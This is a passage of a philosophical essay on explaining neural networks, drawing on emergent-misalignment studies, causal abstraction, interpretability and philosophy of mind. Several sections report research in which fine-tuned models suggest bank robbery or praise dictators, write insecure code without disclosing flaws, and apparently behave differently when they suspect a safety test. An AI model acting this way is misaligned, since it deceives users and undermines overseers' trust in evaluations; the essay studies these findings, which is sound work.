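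Sober's reply also counts against a claim in Millière and Buckner (2024), *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*. They write that a complete mathematical description of a language model as one composite function would be useless, on its own, for explaining the model's behavior in specific contexts. They want explanations that identify causes, and they count something as a cause if intervening on it would change the effect. But the composite function, written out in the order of the computation, lists thousands of steps where one can intervene and determines the result of each intervention. It therefore explains a single output by their own standard, though very badly for most purposes. They are more convincing about capacities. Saying that a model "only" multiplies matrices or predicts tokens, which they call the Re-description Fallacy, does not settle whether it has a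 particular ability.

### The trouble with jade

Jaegwon Kim used multiple realizability to argue against the special sciences in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992). His example was jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist examines a hundred pieces of jade, finds them all green, and concludes that jade is green. If all hundred were jadeite, the geologist has no reason to expect nephrite to be green. A law about jade would really be two laws, one for each mineral. Kim argued that if many different physical states realize pain, then pain is like jade, and mental states are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a phrase that McClamrock quotes in *Emergence Unscathed* before arguing against it. Fodor replied in 1997 that the special sciences do find reliable laws about things with very different physical makeups,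 so that variety alone cannot rule such laws out.

Kim's worry applies to only some generalizations about networks. Every network for the absolute value gives the same output for 3 and −3 in exact arithmetic, because the shared function guarantees it, just as size and rigidity guarantee what happens to the peg. But a researcher who damaged a hundred copies of A would find that deleting either path always leaves half of the inputs with the right output, and might conclude that networks for the absolute value survive damage fairly well. B is a counterexample, since it fails on every input except 0 when it loses its skip connection. For generalizations about damage, "network that computes the absolute value" is a kind like jade. Finding out whether a generalization has this problem requires understanding what guarantees it or testing it on new cases that differ in their details.

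### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a generalization that connects two seemingly unrelated properties of language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

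The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found rates of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model.

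Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the broad misalignment, so fine-tuning on code in general was not the cause. In the other control, the code had the same flaws, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, although the model had learned to write nearly the same text. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who wrote it.

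A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. This defines "harmful" exactly, in terms of another network's outputs. Someone with both sets of weights, the grading instructions and the random seeds could derive every one of these rates, but a description of the weights does not state the regularity.

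### A feature that controls the effect

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment and examined the models' internals. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight further areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these areas, but not after fine-tuning on correct ones. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

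To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to approximate a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large stock. These directions are the features. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's activity on ordinary text, and it found 2.1 million of them. They then took these steps:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and measured how much more active each feature was after fine-tuning.
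2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the original model's internal vectors and checked whether its answers became misaligned. Researchers call this steering.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, and subtracted these from the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.
5. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

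The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a persona without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

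Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice makes a malicious character more active because that is an easy way to raise the probability of such output, and the model then shows the character's other habits too.

### What the generalization predicted

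Someone who had only the weight changes from training on insecure code could have found the misalignment by asking the model the right questions. But they would have needed a reason to ask about dictators, since tests of its programming would have revealed only bad programming. The generalization that training on bad answers in one area leads to harmful answers in others also covers models trained later, including the one that learned bad advice about cars, while these weight changes entail nothing about them. Someone with the starting weights, the examples and the training program could also derive the car-advice model's behavior, but only by carrying out the training.

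Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75 percent of the code or 25 percent of the health advice was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 percent, when none of the models' answers counted as misaligned. This was a false alarm about those models, but it correctly predicted the effect of more bad data.

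Nadaf tested whether the persona exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on the same answers twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. The differences between the model's internal vectors gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would. When he removed the shared directions from the internal vectors throughout a harmful fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers was 0 instead of 27.7 percent. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

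These results support the persona explanation, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have blocked the fine-tuning as a whole rather than only its spread to other subjects.

When Nadaf removed the same directions from the weight updates instead, the misalignment rate hardly changed, from 26.7 percent to 26.6. Different sets of weight changes therefore led to nearly the same behavior. Someone who examined only the weight changes could easily have misidentified the cause of the misalignment.

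The persona explanation has had failures too. In the same model, Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast with the security course. Models that he fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and those fine-tuned on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8 percent of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activate persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably produce misalignment, as it should have if the features were the whole cause. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did reliably produce it. The form of the text evidently matters as well, and the persona explanation gave no reason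 to expect that.

### Whether misaligned models are like jade

Kim would ask whether "emergently misaligned model" is one kind of thing or several that share a name. Models that start from the same weights are the easiest case. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moves the model's internal vectors in a misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model's heads, and compared this with replacing random heads from the same layers:

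| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. This restored between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the second copy's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers, so the three copies seem to be misaligned in partly the same way. However, the replacement test used only nine prompts. The medical copy also still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so other parts of the network must contribute. Because copies of one model share most of their structure, the result does not show that models with different structures would be misaligned in the same way.

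Vetter and colleagues made a broader comparison of four models from three families. In all four, harmful fine-tuning made features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation more active. About a fifth of the features they selected by description could produce misalignment, while random features almost never did. In the largest model, one feature alone produced it in 62 percent of answers, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning did. However, the features in different families are different directions in different spaces, linked by the descriptions that people or a language model gave them. The effect may also depend on the fine-tuning method, since *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes it as conditional. So far, the evidence suggests a real kind with imprecise boundaries, whose members share the main effect but differ in many details.

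### Testing for a variable inside a network

"Toxic persona" and "the two numbers are equal" are high-level variables, each of which stands for many different settings of a network's units. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such variables correctly describe a network. Méloux and colleagues applied a test based on this theory to the XOR networks. The test requires a change to a variable in the algorithm to have the same effect as the matching change in the network. Israeli and Goldenfeld's test of their summaries of automata was less strict, because it compared only undisturbed runs.

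One task that researchers use for this gives a network two pairs of items. The network has to answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For K, K, M, P the answer is no, because only the first pair matches. A plausible algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

To test whether a network works this way, a researcher also runs it on R, S, T, T, where the first pair is unequal. In the algorithm, inserting this run's "unequal" result for the first pair into the run on K, K, M, P makes both pairs count as unequal, so the answer changes to yes. In the network, the researcher copies the numbers that supposedly hold the first pair's result from the R, S, T, T run into the K, K, M, P run and checks whether the output also changes to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps in which the network and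 the algorithm agree.

The researcher has to know which numbers to copy. A result may be stored in a few units or spread over a whole layer, so researchers look for an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the layer's vector into new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and convert the vector back. Usually they train the map to make the agreement as high as possible and allow it only to rotate or reflect the vector, so the map is linear.

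### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, given a few conditions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different vectors in every layer, and every layer must have some vector that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps to fit in order.

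The proof uses a map flexible enough to work like a codebook. If each input produces its own vector in a layer, the map can pair each vector with its input, and one can calculate any intermediate value of any algorithm from the input. After a swap, the map supplies a vector that leads the rest of the network to the algorithm's answer, so the test succeeds because of the map. Putnam himself argued similarly in 1988 that almost any physical object carries out any simple program if we may match the object's states to the program's steps as we like.

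The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues also matched algorithms to networks that do not solve it. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order both times. With a flexible map, this algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100 percent of swaps, although such models produce gibberish. It also matched two small trained models that never learned the task. In the task with four items, agreement exceeded 80 percent even for a network with random weights.

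Flexible maps sometimes fail in practice. One algorithm for the four-item task, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, matched the network in only about 50 percent of swaps under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the match.

### Restricting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the task with names, a linear map agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm only when the model was fully trained. Earlier in training, its agreement roughly followed the model's accuracy, as one would expect if the algorithm describes something the model learned. But this remedy assumes that networks store information linearly, so a researcher who uses it will miss anything they store in another way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks, trained to repeat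 sequences of symbols, that use clearly non-linear representations, but reports that nobody has yet found a variable represented this way in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively appealing but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. Linear maps, too, sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right.

Another remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, the agreement collapsed, as it would for a codebook with no entries for the new names. This test is easy to run and doesn't require any assumption about how networks store information, but its result depends on how different the new cases are. The same flexible maps had done very well on new sentences that used familiar names.

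One can also penalize the map's complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small networks that they train to read a property off a model's internal vectors, and some proposed counting the bits needed to describe a probe. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate was never settled, but the proposal fits well with Dennett's criterion for real patterns. If we count the bits of the map along with those of the algorithm, a codebook with an entry for every possible input is no shorter than a list of the network's outputs, so the supposed pattern is not real by his standard. A rotation of one layer takes far fewer bits to describe, and it is the same for every input.

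By these standards, the evidence for the toxic persona feature is better than the theorem might suggest. Adding a multiple of one fixed direction is about as simple as an intervention can be. Wang and colleagues picked this direction for its effect on harmful answers, but they picked it from a set that the autoencoder had learned from ordinary text, so the direction itself was not trained to produce that effect. It also worked on models fine-tuned in many different areas. But the researchers tested how one variable affects the rate of harmful answers, which is far from identifying an algorithm. They do not know how a more active persona leads the model to suggest that someone who needs money should rob a bank.

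## Whether descriptions in terms of beliefs, goals and concepts explain a network

Many people who work with language models say that a model knows a fact, wants to please its user or has the concept of a bridge. Similarly, a direction in GPT-4o's internal vectors is named "toxic persona", a phrase that describes a character. Some philosophers see such descriptions as a convenient way to present a mathematical theory that already explains the system. Others think the descriptions explain something the mathematics leaves out, or that they explain a system whenever they predict its behavior well, whatever happens inside it.

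### A gloss on a theory

Egan (2013), in *Explaining representation*, argues that the function, the mechanism and facts about the environment already explain how a system detects edges, and that cognitive content is only a gloss. She accepts that calling a state a representation of an edge shows readers what the theory is about and helps them follow information through the system. But the same mechanism could have a different cognitive content in another environment, so she does not identify the mechanism by its content.

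Egan also thinks that scientists choose cognitive contents partly to suit their readers. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a brain area whose activity correlates with faces, but also with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, scientists say that the area represents faces because people want to know how we recognize faces.

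This account works well for the edge filter. We can drop the word "edge" and still predict every response from the filter's five weights. Nobody can do the same for GPT-4o. Without the phrase "toxic persona", OpenAI's researchers would have a long list of numbers, a record of what happened when they added those numbers to the model's vectors, and little reason to expect the same direction to matter for both insecure code and bad advice about cars.

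Egan could reply that researchers have no theory of GPT-4o yet and that "toxic persona" is a placeholder for one. This would be more consistent than replying that the model's weights, together with facts about its environment, are a theory we can't read, because she ties the explanatory benefit of a function to people's understanding of it. A similar placeholder, "it has learned to add", was once the best description of the transformer that adds modulo 113, and now there is an account in terms of cosines. But until there is such an account of GPT-4o, "toxic persona" explains things that nobody can explain another way, so calling it a gloss is mostly a prediction about future research.

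### Mistaking a picture for a sphere

A theory without cognitive content may also have trouble explaining what people do when they make a mistake. Matthen, in *Representationalism Defended*, uses the example of a lighting effect that looks exactly like a sphere. The visual system performs the same computation for the effect as for a real sphere and produces the same result, C, so nothing in a description of the computation counts as an error. Yet people who see either one reach for it with a cupped hand, and if they see it on a slope, they expect it to roll. They have learned that spheres roll, rather than that whatever produces C rolls, because they can also tell spheres from lookalikes without using their eyes. Matthen concludes that they expect the object to roll because they take it to be a sphere.

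Egan would say that people compute C and usually succeed because C usually comes from spheres. Matthen adds that people tend to treat whatever produces C as a sphere, and that this tendency explains both their responses and their success. If children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest all came to respond the same way, he would take the tendency to be innate rather than something the theorist has read into the system.

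A list of the causal links between C and each response could avoid the word "sphere", but it would grow every time people learned something new about spheres, even by touch in the dark. Someone who says that people take the object for a sphere can predict that they will apply the new knowledge to whatever produces C.

In replying to the published version of Matthen's comments, Egan says she thinks computational theories should explain how states come to be about things, so they cannot start by assuming that they are. She adds that showing that content is essential requires looking in detail at actual computational models and at what would happen in other circumstances, and that Matthen does not attempt this.

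### What the rest of the system can use

Heemskerk does attempt it, with a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who described each face by 50 numbers. Half of these measure shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and half measure appearance, such as the color and texture of the skin. Each face cell in the monkey's brain has an axis, also a list of 50 numbers, and its response is roughly the dot product of the two lists. Suppose two numbers were enough for shape and two for appearance, and a face has the values 2, 1, 3 and 0. A shape cell with the axis 1, 2, 0, 0 then responds with 2 + 2 = 4, and an appearance cell with the axis 0, 0, 1, 2 responds with 3 + 0 = 3.

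Heemskerk's argument runs as follows:

1. Chang and Tsao explain face recognition partly by distinguishing shape cells from appearance cells.
2. Both kinds of cell compute the same function, the dot product.
3. So the distinction depends on what the cells respond to, which is their cognitive content.
4. If that content changed, the monkey would either stop recognizing faces or recognize them by a different method.
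5. So the content is part of the explanation.

To support step 4, he imagines that all faces become flat but each gives off its own sound, and that the cells somehow respond to the sounds. Then either recognition fails, or the brain succeeds in a way that needs a new theory.

Step 2 is doubtful. The two cells give different outputs for the same face, so in the ordinary mathematical sense they compute different functions, just as two filters with different weights do. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's axis, which come from its measured responses to faces. This is true, but it only concerns where the numbers come from. A better argument for his view is that the mathematics doesn't specify what the numbers measure, and without knowing that, nobody could tell that the calculation is about faces.

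Egan can include this among the facts about the environment, such as correlations between outside conditions and internal states. Heemskerk thinks there are far too many of these correlations, since hands usually appear wherever faces do. He proposes that a property belongs to a state's content only if the system can detect it and later parts of the system can decode it from the state. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons it connects to treat any rate above 50 as 50. The rest of the brain cannot use this neuron to tell green from blue, although a scientist recording from it with an electrode can.

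This criterion doesn't depend on what readers find interesting, so it answers part of Egan's challenge. It also rules out many everyday descriptions. Heemskerk accepts that "face" is still a gloss in this study, because Chang and Tsao defined shape precisely but never defined "face". They showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, but it is only a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes the cells in the same way.

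Researchers can test directly whether a trained network uses a concept. A probe may be able to read the length of a sentence from an internal vector even if no later layer uses that information, so researchers can change that part of the vector and see whether anything else in the network changes.

### Predicting from the outside

Dennett, who proposed the criterion for real patterns, also distinguished three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can calculate the move from physics, follow the program, or treat the computer as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. He called the third way the intentional stance. It is much faster than the other two, and it narrows twenty or thirty legal moves to a few good ones.

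Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, recommends the intentional stance for judging whether a network's decision is justified. People judge a council's ban on tall buildings by asking for the council's reasons, not by scanning its members' brains. In one example, a network uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of a new offense. Suppose it believes, in effect, that prisoners are high-risk only if they are over 21 and their offense scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will rate an 18-year-old with an offense scored at 7 as low-risk. If the network treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, knowing that would be enough to challenge its score.

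Short descriptions of this kind can be surprisingly accurate. Zerilli mentions a risk assessment tool that draws on 137 variables, although researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions. (It may not be a neural network.)

He requires an explanation to be brief and give reasons, as well as predict what the network does. He accepts that engineers need to know more about a network's workings to repair it, and that a belief may be hard to judge even when people know what it is. For example, a medical network might learn that asthma patients recover unusually well from pneumonia. The likely reason is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, but the network's "belief" does not reveal this.

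Zerilli also assumes that the networks he discusses are too simple to hide their motives. This assumption is reasonable for a network that sorts prisoners by risk, but not for language models, which can learn to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses a stronger view, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. To do that, the hypothesis has to be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and be easy to use. If a friend wants coffee, one can predict that she will buy some, stop after several cups, and may want more tomorrow. The hypothesis that an apple wants to fall predicts nothing that gravity does not predict better. Interpretationists don't require the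 system to be conscious or to have any particular internal state.

Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists can make a case that language models have beliefs. A model predicts the next word, but it is hard to use that fact to work out how the model will answer a question about a social situation. Predicting the answer by treating the model as having beliefs is much easier and often accurate enough.

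The strength of this case depends on the rival explanations. GPT-4 decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others". McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis that it favors likely text predicts this error, whereas the hypothesis that it knew the cipher and wanted to decode the message predicts "otters". Interpretationists can treat the error as the equivalent of a slip of the tongue, but the more often they have to do so, the weaker the belief hypothesis becomes.

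Interpretationism also does not address internal differences that do not affect behavior. Anyone who attributes beliefs based only on behavior has to describe networks A and B in the same way, and those beliefs would not help to predict how each network responds to damage.

### "It only multiplies matrices"

Some people reject all such descriptions on the ground that a language model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. Spelled out, the argument is:

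1. Everything a language model does consists of simple operations, such as multiplying matrices.
2. None of these operations has concepts or beliefs.
3. If none of the operations that make up a system has concepts or beliefs, the system has none either.
4. So a language model has no concepts or beliefs.

Critics usually leave the weak step, step 3, unstated. A piano consists of hammers that strike strings, and no single strike is a harmony, but pianos produce harmonies. Brain activity likewise consists of neurons firing. Millière and Buckner accept that the conclusion would follow if there were evidence that a system of this kind cannot have the capacity in question. Without such evidence, the same argument would imply that a transformer cannot do trigonometry. Steps 1 and 2 are also true of a GPT-2 with random weights, so they cannot settle whether training gave the network anything that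 deserves to be called a concept.

Rejecting the argument does not show that language models have beliefs, since a system made of the same kind of parts could lack them. A sceptic can argue that the models mostly retrieve memorized answers. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, whose makers had stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. The sceptic's worry is serious because networks can memorize millions of randomly labeled examples.

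Millière and Buckner treat memorization as a hypothesis to test. The SCAN test, for instance, measures whether a network can turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including commands that combine words in ways not found in the training examples. Early networks did badly, but several transformers have since scored well or even perfectly, usually with changes to their design or training. Large models are harder to test this way because their training text may contain almost any pattern. Still, retrieval alone cannot explain how an OpenAI model solved an open problem in mathematics in 2026.

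A sceptic can also compare language models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without having beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald defend this view against the objection that models write new sentences, arguing that a model can get both its words and the ways to combine them intelligibly from human text. They think new names are a harder problem. When they asked ChatGPT to invent a name for a historical figure, it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" who was evidently Robespierre. Nobody had used that name for him before, so its reference did not come from the training text. They think the best reply is that readers give the name its meaning, but that this reply risks implying that marks the wind leaves in sand have meaning too.

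Some sceptics hold that beliefs require consciousness or sensory contact with the world. These objections are about what a belief is, so no description of the network's matrix multiplications would answer them.

### From weights to beliefs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that to know a system's beliefs and goals, researchers have to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to each one. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too. If an AI system represents that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group, it matters a great deal whether the system believes this, has it as a goal, or only supposes it to see what would follow.

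Chalmers would ultimately like a "thought log", a record of all of a system's most relevant attitudes over time. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he uses "attitude" broadly enough to cover a thermostat, which can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70. Few people would conclude from this that a thermostat has a mind. He also thinks more precise categories might one day replace "belief" and "desire".

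Chalmers compares the task to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Someone who has a network's weights and can run it is in much the same position, and the difficulty is working out the network's beliefs from its weights and internal activity. Chalmers suggests that the weights encode beliefs the network has even when it is not using them, and that the internal activity encodes the beliefs that are active at the moment.

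### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a step in this direction. They work at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to identify internal states that the model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an internal vector affects the vectors at the end of the network:

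$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. To read an internal vector, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and score the result against the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. This gives a ranked list of the words that such a vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list can include words that the model would say in a suitable context, even when it is about to say something else.

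In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the vector's components in the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" to the vectors for the user's message, the model reported lightning when its report was due and not before.

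The researchers also split the model's vector for each concept into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. After scaling both parts to the same size, they used each one to replace the item the model had thought of with another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the lens part and 5 percent with the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to zero when the researchers prevented it from activating the lens directions in later layers.

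By Heemskerk's criterion, this is better evidence than the macaque study, because it shows that later layers use the information. The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so their link to the model's output is partly built in. The results are therefore stronger evidence when the model does a task without writing the answer. In one case, the model worked out 3² − 2, as instructed, while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word was in the text the model was writing.

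The lens does not show everything that affects the model's output, so a log of lens words would be incomplete. When the researchers asked the model to continue a story set in the past, its continuation used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear if they instead asked when the events took place.

The method also falls short of Chalmers's requirements because it finds only words, and he asks for propositions and attitudes. During some safety tests, for example, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. One natural explanation is that the model had believed it was in a test, but it might only have suspected or supposed this, and the word "fake" is consistent with all three.

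Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. They compare their findings to the global workspace theory of the brain, which holds that a small shared store makes information available for reasoning and speech, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's paper changed during their exchanges with the company, partly in response to their questions.

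### A husky in the snow

An image classifier's mistake lets us compare explanations that cite its weights, the algorithm it learned, or a belief attributed to it. Zerilli describes a network that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues studied in 2016. It had learned to tell wolves from huskies, but the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow and the huskies did not. Suppose it is given a photograph of a husky in snow and labels it "wolf".

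From the weights and the pixels, one can derive the answer. One can also say that the network believes snow indicates a wolf, and that it has detected snow in this photograph. For the learned algorithm, take an invented one. The network measures how bright the lower half of the picture is, *b*, and how wolf-like the face is, *f*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It answers "wolf" whenever

$$3b+f>2$$

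The husky has a face score of 0.1. In snow, where *b* is 0.8, the total is 2.5, so the answer is "wolf". On grass, where *b* is 0.3, the total is 1.0, and the answer is "husky". On white sand, where *b* is 0.7, the total is 2.2, and the answer is "wolf" again. The three explanations answer different questions about what would have happened:

| What if… | Weights | Algorithm | Belief about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
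| the husky stood on grass? | "husky", after a run | "husky" | "husky" |
| the husky stood on white sand? | "wolf", after a run | "wolf" | "husky", which is wrong |
| one pixel were brighter? | the exact new score | at most a tiny change | no answer |
| someone deleted a unit? | the new answer, after a run | an answer if the unit's role is known | no answer |
| the training photographs had also shown huskies in snow? | no answer | no answer | no answer |

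To answer the last question, one has to know how training produced the network.

Correcting the belief to "bright ground indicates a wolf" gives the right answer for sand, but the wrong one for a very wolf-like animal on fairly dark ground. With *f* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.4, the total is 2.1, so the network outputs "wolf" although the ground is not bright. To cover this case, the belief would have to include the face and how much each factor counts, which would make it a restatement of the algorithm. The simple version is still enough for Zerilli's purpose. Snow is not a property of wolves, so anyone who knows that the network relies on it can reject the answer as unjustified.

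Attributing a belief adds little here because the classifier has only one kind of response. It could add more for a language model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If the model believes this, it should also give the same answer in French, and tell people who want to visit the Australian parliament to go to Sydney. An algorithm that explains the first answer might not explain the others. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that language models are often inconsistent. If the model sends the visitors to Canberra, the prediction based on the belief is false, and the model's mistake about the capital needs another explanation, perhaps that Sydney appears more often in the training text. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask the model many related questions, or find an internal state that changes all the answers together when it is altered.
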